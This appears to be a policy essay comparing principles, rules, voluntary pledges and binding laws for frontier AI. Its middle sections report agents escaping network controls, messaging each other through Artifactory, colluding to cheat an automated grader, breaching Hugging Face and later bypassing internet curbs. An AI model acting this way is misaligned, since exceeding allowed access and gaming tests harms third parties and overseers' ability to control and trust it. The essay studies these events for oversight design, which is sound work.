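| Use adequate methods to test its models | Covers new dangers, new methods and every stage of development | The developer can't be sure what is adequate, and an inexperienced regulator can't easily contradict it |
| Before release, evaluate each model for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, involve independent testers, and take the results into account | A developer that skips the tests clearly breaks the law | Weak tests still comply, and other dangers fall outside the text |
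| Before release, also give the testers 30 days with a version that doesn't refuse requests, let them retrain it and give it software tools, and send the results to the regulator | Officials can check compliance from dates and records | Thirty days may be too short for one model and a waste of time for another |
| Before release, run a named set of 200 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each, and hold back any model that completes more than 40% of them | Two officials would reach the same answer, and the developer can predict it | The developer can train for the test, better models make it obsolete, and the pass mark may be wrong |

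The main technical obstacle to the most detailed version is elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities. A model may fail a hacking task when a tester simply asks it to do the task, then succeed once the tester has retrained it or connected it to the right software. The methods that work can differ from model to model, and the developer's own staff usually know them best. A developer could therefore run all 200 tasks exactly as the law required, put little effort into elicitation, and report a reassuringly low score.

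The 30-day version is easier to defend than its detail suggests, because officials can set a period of access and a list of permissions without knowing how to test a model for hacking ability. Those terms would also go out of date more slowly than a list of tasks.

The last three versions all begin to apply only "before release", which is a weakness because in July 2026 unreleased models did serious harm while their developer was testing them.

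### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a large online platform for sharing AI models and data. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers by themselves. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards and ran behind controls designed to keep them off the internet. They got around those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. The model mainly responsible was a research model used only inside OpenAI.

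Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* describes how, weeks earlier, agents had misused Artifactory, a program that stores and distributes software packages, to reach the internet and leave messages for each other. OpenAI staff noticed in May and blocked the access, but agents kept finding other ways to reach the internet through May and June. In early July they used Artifactory so heavily that it failed and OpenAI had to rebuild it. The managers handling the outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. Agents working on ExploitGym, a difficult set of hacking problems, then reached the internet again.

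Around 1,200 AI agents worked together to cheat on tests that included impossible problems, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The agents looked for ways to make an automated grader accept false answers, and the attack on Hugging Face became part of that effort. Some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, but others took over from them.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July. Its staff had not realised at first that their own agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, and only then learned from Hugging Face that the credentials had already been cancelled because of the attack.

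### Do the seven assumptions still hold?

Schuett and colleagues say that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if any of these assumptions turned out to be wrong:

- A: People understand the risks from frontier AI poorly, and the risks change quickly.
- B: Many safety practices are still new.
- C: Frontier developers are best placed to invent better ones.
- D: Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
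- E: Regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information.
- F: Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
- G: Frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

The July intrusion supports assumption A in one respect. OpenAI called it the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without authorisation, although agents had escaped from test environments before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published a report in May with 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The motive for the intrusion was also unclear at first. Early reports said that the agents broke in to steal answers, but the later investigation found that they were studying how to exploit the grading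 system.

People also disagree about how alarming it was. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Engadget treated it as a failure of safeguards in a test setup with limited protections. Policymakers using the framework are supposed to ask how far experts agree about a risk, and experts plainly disagree about this one.

Assumption A is less convincing as a description of what went wrong inside OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach. By the end of May, staff knew that agents had escaped once, and they could have stopped the tests and told senior managers without a theory of how agents cooperate. A rule requiring both steps after any escape might have prevented the attack, though OpenAI might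 not have recognised every later escape.

The investigation gives good evidence for assumption B. Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research had far too many agent messages to read by hand in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. If specialists have no dependable way to reconstruct an incident like this, a regulator can't yet write a detailed method into law. But regulators need not treat ordinary computer security as new.

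Assumption C combines two abilities, inventing safeguards and noticing when they fail, and a company can be good at the first without being good at the second. Developers have invented important safety methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback. But although only OpenAI had the logs in which the agents' messages appeared, it saw some of the messages and didn't understand what they meant. Outsiders have invented safeguards too. Schuett and colleagues themselves credit METR with first developing the kind of company policy that ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. Part of the developers' advantage comes from controlling who can study their models, and a law could reduce that advantage by giving outside researchers access.

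OpenAI invited the outside investigators in and published findings that embarrassed it, which counts against a very cynical view of its incentives. But it also set the terms of their review. They could examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and they spent only a few days in the company's offices. The review therefore left out most of the period in which OpenAI had missed the warnings, which OpenAI covers in its own, less detailed report. OpenAI's control over the review fits assumption D, as do the cases where developers have weakened their own safety commitments. The paper acknowledges that bad incentives could favour either kind of norm, because a company that exploits a vague principle may also look for loopholes in a precise rule.

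On assumption E, regulators' access to information now looks like a more pressing problem than their expertise. Some governments have built up technical staff since 2024, and others can use outside experts, as the European AI Office does with METR. But Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, told The Indian Express that he could not know whether the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented, because companies still reported such incidents voluntarily. A legislature can pass a reporting requirement much faster than a government can train experts.

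The difficulty of the investigation also weakens assumption F. If three specialists found it so hard to establish what had happened, even with the company's cooperation, officials may struggle to judge a safety case for a model that nobody has used yet. A regulator reviewing OpenAI's tests beforehand would have read that the agents had no internet access, and might well have accepted this.

A detailed technical rule could have failed too. A ban on network connections might have exempted Artifactory, since the agents needed software packages. So F may still be right about technical safeguards, but it is probably wrong about procedures, because writing "report any escape within 72 hours" is easier than deciding whether a company's approach to reporting is adequate.

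Frontier developers remain few and rich, as assumption G requires, and they have already operated under some uncertainty. In June 2026 the US government in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls this a de facto licensing scheme. All three leading developers have also published blueprints for federal legislation, so they may want more certainty than they have, even if they can survive without it.

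These results favour principles for technical safeguards, but rules from the start for reporting incidents, keeping records and admitting investigators. This extends the proposal only modestly, since it already has specific reporting requirements. The rules could include what METR suggested after the intrusion. It wants companies to log every serious incident and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones. The investigators would be able to run the models involved and examine the training data, and would establish which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive anyone, and whether something in the training had caused the behaviour. A legislature could require all of this without knowing what the investigators would find.

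### Firm rules and red lines

ARI wants a "rules-based" federal law, but its conditions for one are quite general. Standards must be mandatory, and a government authority must have the final say over them. Models must pass tests before release, and those that turn out to be dangerous must have "adequate safeguards", which is as much a principle as anything in Schuett's proposal. Someone independent must check that developers comply, and the government would have to do this at first because a private market for it does not yet exist.

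The main difference is who decides what the law means in practice. Under the principles-first plan, developers choose how to comply and officials then judge the result. ARI would let developers advise, but says companies that might gain from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. The missed warnings at OpenAI make this a reasonable worry. But regulators would still need to learn what rules to write, and they would have to get much of that knowledge from the developers.

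ARI's best argument is for a fair and clearly defined process for restricting or pausing deployment when a developer breaks the standards or a model seriously endangers the public. Under a broad principle, an official could approve a friendly company's model and delay a critic's, and each decision would be hard to challenge. The restrictions of June 2026 show that a government may intervene even without a clear process. A precise procedure would protect developers from arbitrary decisions and make it harder for officials to avoid acting. It could also work with a vague test of danger, just as a criminal trial follows detailed rules of procedure but may depend on whether somebody acted "reasonably".

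Other advocates of firm rules want red lines, which are prohibitions that apply whatever the benefits of breaking them. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open appeal of September 2025, urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. A red line might forbid a use, such as letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons; a behaviour, such as an agent copying itself to other computers without permission; or a capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

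Flat prohibitions suit outcomes that almost nobody defends. Governments that can't agree on how much risk is acceptable may still agree that certain things should never happen. Like other firm rules, flat prohibitions also leave developers little room to argue about costs.

How well a red line works depends on its type. People decide how to use a system, so they can obey a ban on a use. Enforcing a ban on a capability requires finding out whether a model has it, which brings back the problems of elicitation. A ban on a behaviour is often easy to apply after the behaviour has happened, but harder to obey. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break into Hugging Face, and a law against it would not have changed what the agents did that week. But it could have given OpenAI a stronger reason to stop the tests in May, particularly if crossing the line meant an automatic halt until a regulator was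 satisfied. A red line therefore needs a consequence, and it works best alongside a general duty that covers conduct leading up to the line.

### The case for holding back new law

Some writers oppose both new principles and new rules. The law professor Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general laws on negligence, defective products and fraud can handle new technologies, and that courts should adapt them case by case after real injuries. He agrees that broad standards suit fast-changing technology better than rules do, but he opposes new statutes and agencies. He writes that people have greeted new media, from the printing press to comic books and video games, with excitement, then fear, then restrictions that look excessive in hindsight.

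Dickinson also raises two objections that apply to the principles-first plan. The first is that officials may use their discretion to protect or advance their careers, by pursuing cases that bring publicity or avoiding decisions they could be blamed for. Staff at the US Food and Drug Administration get blamed if they approve a harmful drug, but few people notice the patients who suffer when the agency delays a good one. A regulator with broad power over AI models would face similar pressures.

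His other objection is that US agencies have become very slow at making rules, a problem that lawyers call ossification. They must prepare analyses, answer comments and get ready for lawsuits, so many avoid making rules. If he is right, a principles-based regime meant to be temporary may become permanent. Schuett and colleagues say that rules should follow as best practices emerge and regulators gain capacity, but they set no date or test for this. A legislature could reduce the danger by requiring the regulator to review each principle every two years and either write a rule or explain publicly why it is too early.

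Dickinson cites the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 as a cautionary example. Congress aimed it at hackers who broke into government computers. In 1996 it extended the law to almost any machine connected to the internet, and employers and prosecutors then used it against people who had merely broken workplace policies on computer use. The Supreme Court ended this in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons. The trouble came largely from a vague phrase, "exceeds authorized access", so the example is at least as much a warning about broad principles as about laws written for one technology.

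Relying on general law may leave a gap. The same statute applies to someone who "intentionally" gets into a computer without authorisation, and no person at OpenAI intended the attack on Hugging Face. Negligence law might fit better, since a court could ask whether OpenAI took reasonable care after the escapes in May. Where nobody can explain what an AI system did, Dickinson points out that courts could also hold the developer liable without proof of fault, or presume carelessness if that kind of accident normally happens only when somebody has been careless. These tools are useful for harms like car crashes, where there is a claimant and a company that can pay, but they offer much less protection against a disaster that no company could pay for.

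The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues for restraint based on the value of information. In comments to the White House science office, it recommends "strategic forbearance", which means applying existing laws, watching what happens, and delaying detailed rules until there is evidence to base them on.

Delaying a rule makes sense when what the regulator would learn by waiting is worth more than the harm the rule would prevent in the meantime. Suppose a proposed rule would be hard to repeal, and is equally likely to work, for a gain of 100 units, or to misfire, for a loss of 60. Adopting it now is worth 20 units on average. If a year's delay reveals whether the rule works, the regulator can adopt it only in the good case, which is worth 50 on average. Waiting is better by 30 units, minus the harm the rule would have prevented during the year. If adopting the rule now would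 cut the chance of a disaster that does 5,000 units of harm by one percentage point, it would prevent 50 units of harm on average, and the regulator should adopt it now.

Waiting is also a mistake if nobody learns anything in the meantime, because the regulator would face the same gamble a year later. The case for waiting therefore also supports mandatory incident reports, since an agency that relies on voluntary disclosure will learn slowly. ICLE also wants Congress to stop states from regulating how developers design and train models, because companies struggle to follow many different laws. Blocking those state laws would remove another source of evidence. ARI would allow federal law to displace state law only narrowly, and only once a strong federal framework exists.

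ICLE's main precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of private human spaceflight for eight years, unless a serious incident occurred, and it has since extended the ban more than once. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent. The industry grew, and the agency gained years of flight data to base future standards on.

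But Congress delayed only the rules to protect people who had chosen to fly. The agency still licensed every launch and enforced safety standards for the general public, who had not agreed to any risk. Similarly, Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests. A similar law for frontier AI would supervise developers from the start wherever outsiders could get hurt, and its pause on other rules would probably have ended in July 2026.

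## Do voluntary commitments change what AI developers do?

While legislators have debated whether to adopt principles, adopt rules or wait, frontier developers have been making public promises about safety. A company can keep such a promise even if the promise didn't affect what it did. OpenAI hired outside experts to look for dangerous weaknesses in GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and four months later it promised the White House that outsiders would test its models in this way. If OpenAI has continued this testing, it has kept its promise, but it might have continued anyway. So we need to find out both whether developers did what they promised and whether they would have done it without promising.

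### From the 2023 pledges to Executive Order 14409

Seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made the first White House commitments in July 2023, and nine more had joined by the summer of 2024. Some of their eight promises described actions, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on what models can do. Others were closer to aspirations, such as using AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

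The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies, and later four more, promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A safety framework is a developer's own document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, so it could make this promise easier to keep by setting them high.

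Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that the Biden administration knew pledges alone would not be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. Seventeen months later, he signed Executive Order 14409 (PPC Land, 2026). It allowed 30 days for the government's voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the cut as "the AI industry’s latest victory" against heavier federal oversight. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026), but it didn't oblige them to do anything, so their praise is little evidence of its effect.

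Outsiders can't easily find out how the review works. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that under the order, officials keep secret how they test models' cyber capabilities and how capable a model must be to qualify for review. The order did not require secrecy for the voluntary framework itself, but at an August briefing officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish that either. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that people in the industry worry that firms outside the briefing might not volunteer because they know too little about the scheme.

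Officials have good reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing the hacking tasks would let developers train for them and might help attackers. They have less reason to keep the terms of participation secret. A voluntary scheme works partly because companies care about their reputations, and outsiders can't criticise a company for failing to meet terms they haven't seen.

### The White House accord

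The companies that signed the White House accord in September were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, which sets out four layers of controls and audits:

- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, as well as models that hack into systems in unintended ways.
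- An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

Banks and other regulated companies already use a similar structure so that managers aren't the only people who decide whether their own controls are adequate. But the accord has no penalties, and the National Law Review points out that no federal agency supervises it. It doesn't name auditors, set qualifications for them or require anyone to publish their findings, and it doesn't specify what the board committee must do about a serious problem. An auditor could therefore find that a model's safeguards had failed and report it to the board, and the company could still release the model without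 anyone outside knowing about the failure.

None of the four layers gives one company a role in checking another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could create some peer pressure, but each remains responsible for its own controls and chooses its own auditor.

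The accord's wording is weak too. *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, is by a writer whose team negotiated agreements with companies for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. In the accord, the executives say only that they "believe" each company "should" implement the four layers. The writer says a government lawyer would strike both words immediately, because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. The accord uses the firmer "will" only where the companies agree to hold meetings.

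This reading is slightly too harsh. The accord's last lines add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A signatory that never hired an auditor would therefore have broken that commitment, although in September it had no deadline for hiring one.

Sanger reports that the companies went further than in 2023 in one respect, by committing to embed outside experts in their development work, where the experts could blow the whistle if something went wrong. The four layers mention only an external auditor or evaluator. The text allows for someone who works inside the company every day or someone who visits twice a year, though the first might notice much more.

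The companies made their promises more precise on 3 December, when they met members of the White House's AI task force. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing controls by 31 December 2026. Each is also to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review its compliance by the same date. These are still soft norms, but some now work like rules. On 1 January, anyone can ask a company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be some evidence that it missed the deadline.

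The order of the dates is a little odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit. The auditor could help to improve the standards, but may then be reluctant to find fault with them.

*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February, so the task force's members should be able to see whether the companies met their first deadlines before the task force finishes its work. They have also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, including model control and accountability.

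### The case for promises

In their Brookings article on soft law, Gary Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez defend voluntary norms mainly for their speed and flexibility. A government or an industry group can adopt or revise such norms without legislation, try several approaches at once, and apply them across national borders. Legislation is much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU passed it three years later. By then, ChatGPT had appeared and legislators had added duties for general-purpose models.

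Flexibility is a weaker argument for voluntary commitments than it seems. The National Law Review suggests that a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than one that specifies how to build a model. That is probably true, but it supports principles over detailed rules, and principles can also be binding. Making a norm voluntary also lets the company change it overnight, which helps if the company has learned something but does harm if the norm has merely become inconvenient.

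A voluntary norm can spread across borders more easily than a statute. In the "Paris call for AI safety and security" of November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, endorsed a shared set of commitments without negotiating a treaty. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. But countries and companies can decline a pledge just as they can decline a treaty. The US and Chinese governments stayed out, as did Google and Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

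Another argument for voluntary commitments is that they help people learn how to write better laws. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, applies this to "if-then commitments", which specify the safeguards that must be in place if a model acquires a certain dangerous capability. Because research alone might take decades to produce a mature way of managing AI risks, he wants companies to treat their commitments like early versions of a product, releasing them in a rough state and improving them through use. He would judge a company less by the rigour of its first framework than by how often it revises the document and whether it lists and resolves the open questions. In his view, policymakers could encourage this process instead of imposing detailed regulations or waiting. Karnofsky joined Anthropic soon after he published this argument.

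Companies may also cooperate more readily with norms they helped write. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) counts this as a strength of soft law, but treats voluntary norms as a first stage that should lead to statutes. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation. Londono sees it as a positive step in many ways, but he thinks it leaves questions about the governance of frontier AI unanswered.

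### The case against them

The simplest objection to voluntary commitments is that they don't change a company's incentives. A developer that releases a model two months late to finish its tests loses customers to one that doesn't wait. The CFIUS writer argues that the accord leaves the companies with the same commercial reasons to keep making their models more capable. Sanger adds that other industries don't get this much trust. Boeing can't certify its own aircraft, and drug companies can't approve their own drugs.

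Voluntary commitments might also take the place of laws. A government under pressure to act can announce pledges instead of legislating, and a company facing a bill can point to what it has already promised. The Federation of American Scientists warns of "a decade of voluntary commitments" with no enforceable accountability at the end of it. It is hard to know whether pledges have replaced laws, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without them. The accord's signatories agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but they set no date for doing so.

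Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who writes on the ethics of technology, argued in 2026 that repeated declarations nobody enforces weaken norms. If he is right, a broken pledge is worse than none, because companies and the public learn from it to expect little from the next one.

The American pledges give his claim some support. The accord is less detailed than the 2023 commitments, although three years of experience should have made more detail possible. Seoul is a counterexample. Published safety frameworks began as a company policy, became a shared promise there, and then became a legal requirement in California. Repeating a norm seems to weaken it when people repeat the words and ignore earlier failures, but it can strengthen the norm when each version adds a new date, document or duty, as the meeting of 3 December did to a small extent.

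### Scoring developers against their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments of 2023, using only what each company had disclosed publicly. For the Seoul commitments, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries.

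Two scorecards assess developers more broadly instead of testing particular pledges. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much developers disclose about their data, models and users. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index.

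| Scorecard | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 16 companies, on the White House commitments of 2023 | Average a little over half of the available points; OpenAI highest with 83% |
| Stelling and colleagues, 2025 | 12 safety frameworks | From 8% to 35% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Disclosure by major developers | Average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 |
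| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Eight companies | Best grade C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI |

All four sets of scores predate the events of summer 2026, so they don't show how developers responded to those events. They also measure different things, and a low score doesn't always mean the developer broke a promise.

The companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, for example, when scored against the White House commitments, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company with excellent security might still score zero if it said nothing in public, and it may have good reasons not to describe its defences. So the researchers could not tell which companies were careful. They concluded that companies should make verifiable disclosures about how they meet their commitments. For security, a confidential inspection with a published verdict would probably work better than full disclosure.

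The criteria used to score the frameworks require more than the companies promised in Seoul, so a framework that scores 35% may still satisfy the pledge. Stelling and colleagues also estimated that a company could reach 52% just by adopting the best practice already present in each part of the 12 documents. This comparison is more damning than the raw scores because it measures developers against what their competitors already do. Most frameworks did not specify when the company would pause development, although the Seoul signatories had promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't control.

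The transparency index's average score rose from 37 to 58 between its first two editions, and some of the researchers hoped public scoring would keep pushing it up. The average fell in 2025, partly because that edition used different questions and included additional companies. But the averages still suggest that disclosure can decline as well as grow.

The Seoul commitments provide the best evidence that a promise can change behaviour. Before the summit, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published a safety framework. By late 2025 there were 12, including those from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The deadline probably helped, because journalists and campaigners could check on a particular day which companies had published. Companies also knew that Europe and California were preparing laws on the subject, so the pledge may not explain the whole increase. Publishing a framework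 is also a much smaller change than delaying a model because of it.

A dispute over Google shows how hard the other commitments are to check. In March 2025 the company released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for public use, but it published a safety report on the model only some weeks later. TIME reported that August that 60 British politicians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them. The two sides could disagree because the pledge did not specify whether an "experimental" version counts as a release, or appoint anyone to decide.

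About 30% of older soft-law programs mentioned some means of enforcement or implementation, but this finding is less useful here because the researchers did not check whether any of the committees or procedures ever did anything. A program without them could also have worked well if its members took it seriously.

No study has yet measured whether the pledges made models safer. The scorecards mostly assess documents and disclosures, since outsiders can't see much else.

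### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy included a promise to pause the training of more powerful models if the company lacked adequate safeguards for them. This was one of the few promises by any developer that would have been expensive to keep. Anthropic removed the promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

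A small example shows why a developer might regret having made such a promise. Suppose a developer gains 8 units by training a new model at full speed, but each developer that does so causes an expected loss of 6 units to itself and 6 to its rival, through accidents and public backlash. The table gives the developer's own result.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 0 | −6 |
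| Developer continues | 2 | −4 |

Both developers do better if both pause than if both continue. But each gains 2 units by continuing, whatever the other does. A developer that pauses alone because it promised to gets the lowest payoff in the table, and its rival has no reason to pause too.

The table leaves out the effects on the public. If each training run also causes the public an expected loss of 50 units, a developer that pauses alone loses 2 units and spares the public 50. Anthropic's change is easier to defend if a pause would make the rival more dangerous, perhaps because customers and researchers would move to a company that takes less care. In this example, the rival's run would have to become twice as dangerous to cancel out the public's gain from the pause. People who disagree about unilateral pauses mainly need to settle how a real rival would react, and there is little evidence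 on that.

A promise to pause only with a significant lead applies mainly when pausing would do the developer little competitive harm. Several developers are usually close together at the frontier, so the condition may seldom hold when it matters. A promise to pause whenever the main rivals also pause would fit the example better, but each company would need a way to check that the others had stopped. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness, because since 2025 it has allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

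Anthropic changed the policy openly before relying on the change, so it did not break its promise in the ordinary sense. Karnofsky's approach requires companies to revise their commitments. But an outsider can't tell from the number of revisions whether a company has found a better safeguard or has found its existing one too expensive. The outsider would also need to know what the company had learned since the last version, and whether the new version requires more or less of it. By that test, the new reports may be an improvement, but dropping the promise to pause is a retreat.

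The change also shows that we can learn little from a company's policy about how it acts under a shared pledge. Anthropic had signed the Seoul commitments, including a commitment not to develop a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds. Anthropic sets those thresholds itself, so whether the new policy is consistent with that commitment depends on where it sets them.

### The pauses of 2026

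Within months of this change, the two companies were pausing some of their work, though no law required it. Anthropic had already restricted its Mythos model to a small group of partners such as banks and large technology companies. In June, according to Fortune, it gave access to another 150 organisations, which was still far short of a general release.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for deployment for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, which can also reward it for cheating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into other organisations' systems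 during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

A second round followed in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around the controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do.

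These decisions are evidence that developers sometimes slow down without a law forcing them to. They delayed valuable work in a competitive market, and OpenAI gave up a release date. They are weaker evidence that the pledges changed what developers did. OpenAI acted after a public scandal, with customers, investors and politicians watching, and might have done the same if it had never signed anything. The September accord can't explain the August pauses because it came after them.

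The pauses also came late. Sanger notes that nearly all the recent cases of misbehaving agents were discovered after the fact, and so were the incidents that led to these pauses. A promise to pause training until safeguards are adequate is meant to work earlier, before anyone is harmed. Fear of embarrassment is least useful at that stage, because the public doesn't know there is a problem.

Each company also decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. The September incident happened about three weeks after OpenAI lifted its hold on the largest run, which suggests that the first set of improvements did not cover every way an agent could reach the internet. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it did not need outside approval to do so.

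## Who enforces the binding frontier AI laws?

Binding laws let outsiders make some of the decisions that OpenAI and Anthropic made for themselves during the pauses of 2026. In the EU, the European Commission supervises developers of the most capable models and can fine them. In California, the attorney general has to sue and persuade a judge to impose a penalty. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would let the US Secretary of Commerce halt work on a model.

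Each of these laws specifies quite precisely which developers it covers, but not how safe their models must be. Whoever decides what counts as safe enough therefore has much of the practical power.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations) to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold also poses systemic risk if it is just as capable. Any compute threshold misclassifies some models, and these exceptions correct some of those errors.

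Article 55 of the Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including simulated attacks. The developer must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay", and keep the model and its hardware adequately secure. The article does not specify a pass mark for the evaluations or a number of days for reporting incidents.

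Most of the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts finished drafting in July 2025 after consulting developers, academics and campaigners. The Code is voluntary, but developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to write a safety framework and to send the Commission a report on each model before putting it on the market. They must always analyse four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the AI Act requires only "without undue delay". A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

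The Code is voluntary, but it supplies the detail for the binding rules in Article 55. Until official EU technical standards are ready, a developer can rely on the Code to show that it complies with that article. A developer that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but Article 55 still applies to both companies.

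The Code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, so a company could sign it and still write a lax framework. But the company would also have to satisfy Article 55, and the Commission could find that the company had failed to mitigate a serious risk even though it followed its framework perfectly. The Commission might hesitate to do this, since it has officially assessed the Code as an adequate way to comply.

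The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and get access to the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National regulators cannot enforce these duties themselves.

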